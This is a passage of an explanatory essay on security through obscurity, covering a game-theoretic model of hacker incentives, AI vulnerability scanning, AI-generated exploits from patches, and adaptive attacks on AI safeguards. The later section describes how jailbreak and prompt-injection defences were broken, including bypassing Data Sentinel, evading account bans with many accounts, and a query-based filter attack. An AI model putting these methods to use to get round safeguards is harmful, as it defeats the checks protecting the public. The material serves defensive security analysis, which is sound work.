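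Aitel also complained that Swire never defined what makes secrecy "effective" and that nobody could test the theory. That seems fair. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but noted that its variables, such as how much an attacker learns from each attack, can only be "high" or "low". The clinic could use Swire's conditions to see that a secret web address is a weaker defence than a secret alarm, but not to work out how many attempts either would withstand.

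Felten thought Swire had slightly missed the point. In Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, he wrote that cryptographers also keep secrets but are careful about which ones they rely on. The military would do the same if it could, but it can't encrypt a troopship and transmit it, so the navy has to hide the route. Felten compares the route to a secret algorithm, but it works more like a key, because the captain can choose a new route for each voyage and each route is of little use to the enemy once the ship has arrived.

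### A game between honest and malicious hackers

Swire and Anderson mostly take the number of people examining a system as given. Economists would expect hackers to choose their targets, and secrecy might affect honest and malicious hackers differently. Park and Park (2026) built what they describe as the first game-theoretic model of this in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

Each hacker in the model chooses one system to examine, or none. The first to find a flaw in a system wins that system. Honest hackers report the flaw so the owner can fix it, while malicious ones exploit it or sell it. Examining an open system costs nothing, but examining a closed one has a cost k, which could include the work of taking a program apart and the risk that its owner will sue. Park and Park assume that a flaw is usually worth more to a malicious hacker than to an honest one. They give both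 kinds of hacker the same range of skill, so any difference in the results comes from the rewards.

If several hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i wins is

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is his skill, w is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. If three hackers have weights of 1, 1 and 2, their chances are 25%, 25% and 50%. A hacker who is alone always wins. Park and Park then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no hacker could expect to do better by changing only his own.

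One example has two equally skilled hackers, one open system and one closed system. Examining the closed system costs 3. Finding a flaw is worth 2 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one. Each hacker has a 10% chance of being malicious, and neither knows whether the other is.

An honest hacker will never examine the closed system, because he would spend 3 to gain at most 2, so he examines the open one. A malicious hacker would probably have a rival at the open system, where his expected gain is 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. He will probably be alone at the closed system, where his expected gain is 10 × 0.95 − 3 = 6.5, so he chooses that one. As a result, a malicious hacker finds the closed system's flaw 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), and otherwise nobody does. Honest hackers find the open system's flaw 99% of the time.

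The result changes with the cost of examining the closed system. The table assumes that hackers of the same kind follow the same strategy.

| Cost of examining the closed system | Closed: malicious hacker first | Closed: honest hacker first | Closed: nobody | Open: malicious hacker first | Open: honest hacker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 99% |
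| 0.2 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 0% | 84% |

When a search costs 6, the closed system is safer, because even malicious hackers prefer to compete for the open one. Park and Park's proof for two hackers therefore requires that finding a flaw be worth at least twice the search cost to a malicious hacker. Under that condition, whoever finds a flaw is more likely to be malicious in the closed system than in the open one.

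Their main theorem covers any number of systems and a large, uncertain number of hackers with varying rewards. Malicious hackers tend to have higher rewards, and they make up a larger share of the hackers with very high rewards than of all hackers, though they may still be a minority. If there are enough hackers, every closed system is more likely than every open one to have its flaw found first by a malicious hacker, and less likely to have it found first by an honest one, even if the systems differ in value.

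Crowding produces this result. As more hackers arrive, each one's chance of winning any system falls, so incurring k is worthwhile only for hackers with unusually large rewards, who are disproportionately malicious. Among the hackers at the open systems, the proportion who are honest is at least as high as normal.

### How far the theorem reaches

Park and Park estimated how many hackers are enough, assuming that 20% are malicious and that a find is worth 2 on average to a malicious hacker. The figures below are upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower.

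| Average value of a find to an honest hacker | Cost 1, best hacker has 2 times the weight of the worst | Cost 2, best hacker has 5 times the weight of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 63 |
| 1.9 | 54 | 4,303 |

A popular program can realistically attract a few dozen hackers. If an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 0.7%. But many systems attract no one, like the closed system in the worked case, which escaped 81% of the time when the cost was 3. The owner of an obscure program may reasonably hope to be ignored, at least until searching becomes easy.

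A more serious weakness is the assumption that examining open systems takes no effort, when reading somebody else's code takes time. Park and Park need the assumption to hold only for some honest hackers, however few, and they note that people do find flaws by accident. If examining a system takes everybody even a little effort, the proof for very large crowds no longer works, because only people with large rewards will examine anything and the open systems may lose their honest majority. They expect the result to hold for crowds of ordinary size, since a slight increase in effort only slightly changes who examines what. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

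Larger costs can reverse the result. If examining the open system in the worked case cost 2.2, no honest hacker would examine either system. Malicious hackers would choose the open one because it cost less to examine, and they would find its flaw 19% of the time. Nobody would examine the closed system. Publishing code helps only if honest people find it worthwhile to read. Hall and colleagues cite a similar caveat from Schneier, who adds that developers have to fix flaws promptly.

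The model also leaves out the owner's testers, who can read a closed system's code and so aren't slowed by k. If they found 80% of the flaws before release, the malicious hackers' 19% would fall to about 4%. An open project can employ testers too, but a company has less to lose from secrecy than the theorem suggests if it has a large security team (a large A, in Anderson's terms) and few outsiders would test its code even if it were open (a small B).

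Park and Park's definition of openness includes publishing code, promising not to sue honest researchers, and paying them. A company can do the last two and still keep its source code secret. If the owner of the closed system in the worked example paid an extra 5 for a reported flaw, an honest hacker working alone would gain 4 there and 2 at the open system. The model is therefore a stronger argument for welcoming researchers than for publishing code.

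Park and Park's game also ends when somebody finds the flaw, and an honest find counts as a success. In practice, the owner still has to write a fix and customers have to install it. Anderson observed that most attacks on networks used flaws that already had patches. An open system that does better in the game could still suffer more attacks before customers install its fixes, if those published fixes are easier to turn into exploits.

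Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their conclusion. It enlarges the crowd by letting more people look for flaws. It may also discourage honest hackers, whose reports join a growing backlog, and make exploits cheaper for malicious ones. But AI could also lower the cost of examining closed programs. In the worked case, cutting that cost from 3 to 0.2 lowers the malicious hackers' chance of finding the flaw only slightly, from 19% to 16%, but raises the honest hackers' chance from zero to 48%. The closed system is still riskier than the open one, but by less. For a system that was safe at a cost of 6, the same fall would increase the risk, because malicious hackers had previously left it alone.

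### The missing data

Measurements could settle much of this, but Park and Park knew of no rigorous study that tests the case against obscurity. Researchers would need to know what would have happened to an open system if its owner had closed it, or to a closed system if its owner had opened it, and good records are hard to get.

Anderson roughly compared Windows and Linux in the early 2000s, when each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if users count as testers, his formula predicts that it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, and he inferred that Linux made up the difference with better code or better testing. Another possible explanation is that attackers searched Windows harder, because they had more to gain from it and some disliked Microsoft.

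Counts of reported flaws are hard to interpret. A program may have a long list because its programmers were careless, or because many people examined it and its owners published every flaw that was found. A company will have a short list if it fixes flaws quietly or never looks for them. Counting attacks would be better, but victims often don't report them or don't know which flaw the attacker used.

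Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which Anderson cites, found that the number of flaws left in a product fell very slowly, if at all. This fits the K/t formula and suggests that neither open nor closed products were close to running out of flaws. The study doesn't show whether attackers were exploiting open or closed products more.

Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open version and a closed one, since both would start with the same code and flaws. But the versions would soon differ in their programmers, customers and new features, and owners don't choose at random which programs to close. A company that closes its code because it expects attacks may suffer more of them afterwards, even if closing the code helped.

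## What AI code analysis does to hidden and published software

In 2026 software owners had to decide what to publish without such data, while AI models were quickly getting better at finding flaws. Some people concluded that companies should close their source code, because attackers could now scan anything they published. Others concluded that hiding code had become pointless, because AI can also analyse compiled programs, the machine instructions that customers receive when a company keeps its source code private.

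In *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI finally destroys security through obscurity"), Antipov (2026) applied the second conclusion to firmware and industrial equipment. Few people understood the unusual protocols in these systems, which kept most attackers away for years. An AI model can now explain such a system to someone who has never seen one. Antipov advised assuming that an attacker will quickly learn how a product works, much as Kerckhoffs did in 1883.

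Both sides accept that searching for vulnerabilities now takes little effort. They disagree about how much harder it is without the source code, a factor Anderson called λ. Suppose λ stays at 5 while every search becomes a hundred times faster. An attacker who once needed 10,000 hours with the source and 50,000 without it now needs 100 and 500. Hiding the code still makes the work take five times as long, but it delays the attacker by 400 hours instead of 40,000. If AI also lowers λ towards 1, the delay shrinks towards zero.

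### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, announced on 14 April 2026 that it would stop publishing its source code after five years. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave security as the only reason. Pumfleet argued that exploiting an application used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but anyone can now point an AI model at published code and have it search systematically for vulnerabilities. Pumfleet compared publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company left a version called Cal.diy open for hobbyists and hoped to reopen the rest one day.

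Pumfleet also complained that each of the new AI scanning products finds different vulnerabilities, so a company can't tell what is secure. Little overlap between scanners' findings usually means that many flaws remain. If one scanner finds 12 flaws, another finds 10 and only one flaw appears on both lists, the method for comparing two testing teams gives an estimated total of about 120, though that figure is too high if the scanners specialise in different kinds of flaw. Closing the code removes none of these flaws, but it may give the company time to fix them.

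Discourse (2026), whose forum software serves more than 22,000 communities, announced the same month that it would keep its code open, though it agreed with Cal.com about the threat. Its latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues that Discourse had found by running an OpenAI model over its code for several days. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription. A year earlier, Discourse had paid outside firms tens of thousands of dollars for scans that it now considers much worse.

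But Discourse thought that closing the code would hurt defenders more than attackers. A web application sends much of its code to the user's browser anyway, and AI can study the rest from outside by sending requests and examining the responses. Once the source is closed, only the company's own staff can scan all of it.

This argument is weaker against a service like Cal.com's than against a program that customers install. An attacker with the source code can search a private copy for as long as he likes. Without it, he has to test his ideas on Cal.com's servers. Aitel accepted this exception for web applications in his argument with Swire. Cal.com had also rewritten the code that handles logins and data, so old public copies won't reveal everything, but they and Cal.diy may still expose flaws in the code it didn't change. The company can buy the same AI scans as Discourse, but it loses the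 outsiders who might have scanned its code for free.

Discourse also suspected that Cal.com was using security as a convenient explanation for a business decision, since competitors can copy open code and investors may ask why a company gives its product away. Discourse offered no evidence about Cal.com's motives, and it has its own reasons to defend open code, having built its reputation on it.

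### NHS England's order and the government's reply

NHS England, which runs the English health service, went further two weeks later. It told staff that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. A repository is an online store of a program's code and its history. Teams that wanted an exception had to declare it by 6 May and get approval from an engineering board. The order named Mythos as an example of a model that could read and reason about code on a large scale. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary. Willison (2026) writes that it followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defence.

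The cybersecurity consultant Saif Abed called the order a sensible temporary step, but said he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, was much more critical in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026). He wrote that most of the repositories held material such as data sets, guidance and page designs, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. His old unit had published the Covid contact-tracing app's code as soon as the public could download the app, and no security incident resulted.

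He also thought the order came too late, because other people already had copies. Eden had helped to back up every repository. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) made the same objection, and added that attackers could still analyse the running systems.

An attacker with a copy made in April lacks only later changes, so the order protects old code only as NHS England rewrites it. It could better protect code that was still unpublished. The contact-tracing app is also a favourable example for Eden, because many people examined it closely and most NHS code doesn't get that scrutiny.

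On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which advises departments on technology, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It did not name NHS England. It advised departments to keep code open by default. It conceded that published code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis and that AI may increase the effect, but argued that most of the risk comes from flaws that departments are slow to fix, which attackers can often find without the published code.

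A department may still close code if it writes a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow. The exception should be narrow and expire unless somebody renews it. Suppose the clinic with the online records has a program that alerts the auditor when a clerk opens more than a set number of records in a day. A dishonest clerk who read the code could stay just below the limit, so the clinic could justify hiding the limit. Secrecy would be harder to justify for the page that shows patients their results, because any patient can already experiment with it.

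The Service also set a minimum standard for every public system, including a named owner, a way to report flaws and deadlines for fixing serious ones. It told departments not to make code private as a substitute for meeting this standard, and to repair or retire any system they can't maintain safely. This advice may have been awkward for NHS England. *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (Digital Health News, 2025), published four months before Mythos Preview appeared, cites a source who blamed the removal on security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open software. A spokesperson called it a routine clean-up.

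The guidance is sensible, but it relies on user research and doesn't measure how modest the attacker's advantage is. A hospital also can't retire its booking system in a week. For code that has never been public, a short period of secrecy while engineers fix a known flaw may be better than the alternatives, if the repairs are made.

The advice had little effect. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) reported that, by 17 May, estimates of the number of closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, and that NHS England had published no threat model. It also noted that the government enforces its digital standards inconsistently and that NHS England has considerable independence. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) reported on 23 November that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since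 May. At least 152 had disappeared since the start of September. They included code for vaccinations, screening and health statistics, and Näder saw no sign that NHS England was reversing its temporary measure.

### What a published fix gives away

When a company fixes a program that runs on customers' computers, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Many attacks therefore happen during the patch gap, before customers have installed the fix.

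This comparison used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much faster AI could turn a software fix into an exploit. They gave Anthropic's models recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and for the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Firefox's source code is public, but for Windows the models had to work from compiled programs. The researchers first asked for a crash, which shows that the attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it, and then for an exploit that takes control. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview.

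| | Firefox, with source code | Windows kernel, compiled programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws in the test | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it used to cause a crash | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the last crash | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Flaws it turned into working exploits | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Most exploits by any other model | 2 | 0 |

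The Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. The model was also fairly dependable. Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times for each of the 18 flaws, and the model succeeded every time on 7 of them.

The similarity between the two columns does not show that λ is now close to 1, because the two tests differed. The flaws were of different kinds. For Windows, the model received Microsoft's public description of each flaw, while for Firefox the researchers withheld the equivalent. The Firefox exploits had to work only in the JavaScript engine by itself rather than in the whole browser. The weaker models also did worse on Windows, where none of them produced an exploit, so source code may matter more to a less capable attacker.

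The test does show that compiled code no longer hides a flaw well once the developer has fixed it. Finding an unknown flaw in a compiled program is a different task, because the attacker has no fix to indicate roughly where to look. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open source, because flaws are easier to find there, but believes AI will soon find them in shipped products too.

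Some companies also obfuscate their programs, deliberately making the compiled code hard to follow. A customer told the security firm Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation useless. After a couple of weeks of experiments, several of which went wrong, Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering* judged the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

The speed of the attacks matters more for the patch gap than the small differences between the columns. Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished its exploits before then. Microsoft also tells customers how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, to help them decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model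 caused crashes with 13 of those and took full control with one rated unlikely.

Open projects also have a gap between publishing a fix and releasing it to users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, put its fixes in the public code a median of 19 days before it released a version that contained them. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of receiving a fix, 18 days before users could install the corrected browser. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Closed software avoids this delay because the maker can publish the fix and the update together. A company that runs the program on its own servers, as Cal.com does, can install the fix there before any outsider sees it.

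Anthropic ran this study on its own models, with their safeguards switched off. An exploit is also only part of an attack, since a criminal still has to find vulnerable machines, reach them and avoid detection. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. But the PHP attackers of October moved just as quickly. The machines usually hit hardest by n-days, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, often can't be updated until a fixed maintenance period.

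### Who pays for the search

If attackers can buy exploits for a few thousand dollars, defenders need to find the flaws first. Drew Breunig concluded in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. He based this on tests in which the AI Security Institute allowed about $12,500 of computing for each attempt on its simulated network, The Last Ones, and AI models were still making progress at that budget.

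Breunig thought this favoured open source, because everyone who depends on a piece of open code can share the cost of scanning it. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, a package of ready-made code, and each can afford $500 for scans. Together they can spend $500,000 scanning the library, but a company that has an AI model write its own replacement, as some programmers now recommend, has only $500 to check that code. An attacker willing to spend $50,000 could outspend any one company but not the group.

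Breunig acknowledged that an attacker might spend far more to find a flaw in the shared library, because it would let him into all 1,000 companies. Defenders still have an advantage, because one fix protects every user, while attackers who hide their discoveries from one another have to repeat the same searches. But each company would like the others to pay, so the pool may be much smaller than $500,000.

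The argument also supports wide use more than openness, because a million customers of a closed program share the cost of scanning it through the price they pay. But open code also lets a customer who doesn't trust the maker's scan run another.

One attempt at pooling is Patch the Planet, in which security engineers look for flaws in open projects and help to fix them. The first week covered 19 projects, including the programming language Python and the download tool cURL, and produced 37 accepted fixes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By August the effort covered 70 codebases, and Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 possible bugs. About two-thirds of these (1,357) were confirmed and 466 had accepted fixes, so most of the confirmed bugs were still waiting for one.

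Seventy codebases are a tiny share of the open software in use. The maker of a small project may worry that only attackers will scan it. Vikunja, a small open-source program for managing tasks, had a flaw in its public code for almost five years before a researcher reported it. Its developer credits openness for the report, but the flaw had also been visible to anyone for all that time. AI has at least brought the code more scrutiny, since the project fixed 35 catalogued vulnerabilities in about six weeks.

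Finding a software vulnerability now requires little skill, as a journalist's experiment shows. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to look for a flaw. Otto wanted to avoid both abandoned programs and heavily studied systems like Linux, and one model suggested something in between. Otto settled on WordPress, a program for running websites, and chose a file-management add-on that more than 40,000 sites had installed. Six hours later, Otto had a real vulnerability to report, which could let an attacker trick an administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A security company confirmed it within a day.

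Otto reported the flaw, but a criminal could have followed the same advice and found it in the add-on too. This is one success, and journalists are less likely to write about six-hour searches that find nothing. Still, it suggests that moderately popular projects, which have many users and few reviewers, are the most exposed.

The best evidence that defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them comes from much richer organisations. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large American firms that received Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to the others, and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points,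 from 1.4% before the launch.

The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell only because firms disclosed more flaws; the number exploited did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number, the share halves. This suggests that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could see when they issued fixes but not when customers installed them.

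Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This is encouraging for those companies. The researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and seem to have moved to code that it had not already searched.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding more flaws helps only if somebody can fix them, and AI has been less reliable at fixing them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities in open-source programs, including Linux and Chrome. It collected 6,480 attempted fixes and excluded 400 in which a model appeared to look up the official answer. The results for the remaining 6,080 were as follows.

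| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the fixes to succeed completely. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the flaw, as a real bug report might. With carefully checked information, the success rate rose only to 31%, and with wrong information it fell to 15%. More than a third of the fixes that removed the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known way of reaching a dangerous function instead of removing the function, so a slightly different attack might still get through.

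These were difficult cases. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explained in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team wanted severe flaws less than two months old, so that the models could not have memorised the solutions. Each complete fix also required changes in several places. The models used default settings and had a cost limit, and 1Password later acknowledged criticism that such constraints may have reduced their performance. The 26% average is therefore weak evidence of how often AI can fix a simple bug, and success varied considerably even among the six.

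Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, so at the average success rate a complete fix would cost about $8 to $11 to generate. Working out which of the roughly four attempts is correct is harder. A programmer who installs the wrong fix may break the program for honest users, or believe that a flaw is gone when it isn't. Anthropic advised the researchers to check fixes by running the program and to leave the final review to experts.

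Discourse similarly requires an AI agent to demonstrate a suspected flaw in a working copy of the software before a person looks at it. The agent usually supplies a possible fix as well. This reduces the number of false reports that reach the staff, who know the code well enough to judge the fix but still have to keep up with the findings. Discourse has paused cash rewards for outside researchers because so many flaws are now being found that it finds the payments hard to award fairly. The pause removes one of the incentives that Park and Park's model favours.

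Who can repair a flaw also depends on who has the source code. FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) describes a future in which an AI agent can scan thousands of compiled programs in an afternoon. Attackers could exploit any flaws it found, but an organisation that had bought one of those programs would usually have to wait for the maker to fix it. A hospital that learned of a flaw in a scanner's firmware could disconnect the scanner from the network while it waited. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the hospital might have to leave the scanner disconnected or buy another.

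## Testing AI safeguards against attackers who adapt

The AI models that find software flaws have safeguards meant to stop criminals from using them that way. A developer can test a safeguard by counting how many known jailbreaks get past it, but those jailbreaks were written for other targets, and a determined attacker will study this safeguard before starting. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a harder test, which assumes that the attacker knows how the safeguard works and has designed an attack specifically for it, which researchers call an *adaptive attack*.

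The principle doesn't carry over perfectly, because most AI safeguards have nothing like a key. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has to classify them correctly, and an attacker who knows how it works can look for requests it gets wrong. Few filters will stop every such attack, so it makes sense to test how much effort an attack takes as well as whether one exists.

### What the attacker knows and sees

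An attacker can know how a safeguard works without being able to inspect its internals. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows each defence's method, prompts and decision rules but can't read its weights, and can revise the attack over up to ten rounds. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a standard pop-up without revising it.

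Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. Each suits a different kind of product.

| What the attacker sees | What he can do with it | Where the assumption fits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's replies | Trial and error | A chatbot on its maker's servers |
| Replies and numerical scores, such as the probability of each word | Tell whether a failed attempt came close | A service that returns such scores |
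| Everything, including the weights | Calculate which changes to an input will help | A model with open weights, or a stolen one |

A filter's scores can help an attacker a great deal, because he can see when his latest attempt looked slightly less suspicious than the one before and keep improving it. He can't do this against a good cipher, where a nearly correct guess at the key gives no sign that he is close.

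A developer should say which attacker a test covers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites users' prompts, does this clearly. It distinguishes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, one who knows that some such defence exists, and one who knows the exact rule. The experiments cover only the first, and the paper claims no robustness against the last. This leaves open whether the defence would still work if its rule were published.

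### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier with programs that recognise images. An attacker can make such a program mislabel a picture by altering it slightly. The usual attack computes a *gradient*, which shows how each small change to the picture would affect the program's answer, and then makes the most useful changes step by step.

Many defences stopped this attack by making the gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven worked this way. The pictures that fooled the program still existed, and the researchers developed ways to find them without a usable gradient. These defences resembled security through obscurity because they made failures harder to find without removing them.

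Researchers then began to try adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around thirteen defences whose inventors had tried this. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people always have to tailor the attack to the defence. The inventors may have suffered from what Shostack calls creator-blindness.

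### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought people working on language models had forgotten these lessons. They attacked 12 published defences.

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden help. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email.

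The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first calculates changes from the gradient, which requires full access, and they tried it on only one defence. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It makes five attempts per session, sees a reply and a score after each, and gradually learns to write attacks that score higher. The third is an automated search that uses a model to rewrite the most promising attempts so far and keeps the best results. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

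Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The table shows the best results that the automated attackers achieved.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
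| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

On a fixed set of older attacks, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign had been 2%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, and some tests were easier for the attacker than others. To beat StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

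Data Sentinel came closest to having a key. It tells a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. The word is easy to replace, as a key should be, but the attacker never had to guess it. He redefined the task so that the model could still repeat the word, and the main system then did his task instead of the user's.

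Testing against a fixed list of old attacks can mislead, partly because defenders have seen them. A developer who trains a model on 100 known attacks may teach it to recognise only those 100, and the model will then score very well on a test that uses the same attacks or similar ones. An attacker only has to write a different one. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with nearly perfect scores on public lists were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites a separate study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight of the prompt-injection defences tested.

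Together, the human contestants beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of them. But with 500 people trying, someone can beat a challenge even if each contestant has only a small chance of doing so.

The attackers also had advantages that a criminal might lack. When the automated search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The contestants could watch the AI agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, whereas somebody who plants instructions in an email usually can't see what happens next, although they could practise on their own account with the same assistant. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much it would cost to break them.

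One type of defence did hold in a later test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The program probably had an easier job than most filters, since it could search a reply for a particular password, but there is no complete list of sentences that would help someone make a weapon.

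### Five hundred attempts at a 99% filter

In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Nasr and colleagues warn about this kind of figure, because it applies to one known technique. An attacker who changes the technique may do better or worse.

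Suppose a filter stopped 99% of attempts, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently of the others. An attacker who made 500 attempts would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. An attacker who made only 69 would have an even chance.

Now suppose the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts. The attacker gets something through before losing his account only if one of his first five attempts succeeds, a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The ban makes the same filter about twenty times more effective against him, unless he opens more accounts.

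| Accounts | Blocked attempts before the last one closes | Chance that something gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 39% |
| 14 | 70 | 51% |
| 40 | 200 | 87% |
| 100 | 500 | 99% |

If an account costs the attacker $20, he can undo the effect of the ban by buying 100 accounts for $2,000. The developer can make this harder by linking accounts that share a payment card or send similar requests. If it links his accounts in groups of ten and allows each group only five blocked attempts, 100 accounts give him no more attempts than ten did before.

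Bans also affect honest users. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, and a customer sends 1,000 requests a month. If the mistakes are independent, about 170 of every million such customers will have five requests wrongly blocked in a month and lose their accounts. In practice the mistakes will fall mostly on people such as toxicologists, whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

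An attacker with a copy of the filter doesn't need many accounts. He can practise on the copy for as long as he likes without anyone noticing, then send only the attacks that work. He may also practise on a similar filter with open weights. If half of the attacks that beat the practice filter also beat the real one, he has a 97% chance of getting at least one through in five tries. If only a fifth do, his chance is 67%.

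Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps rewording one failed idea will do worse than these figures, and someone who learns from each reply will do better. Bans are most useful against attackers who learn, because they cut off the replies. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat filters from Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether each input was blocked. It took 660,000 queries against one filter and 800,000 against the other, from accounts that were exempt from bans. The 660,000 queries cost about $330. If the filter had blocked half of them and each account had been closed after five blocked queries, the attacker would have needed 66,000 accounts. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone.

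One lucky answer may not help an attacker much. If his project needs answers to 20 different questions and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he will need about 2,000 attempts on average, nearly all of them blocked. He can avoid this by finding one *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a subject. Developers therefore focus their tests and rewards on universal jailbreaks.

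### Layers and bounties

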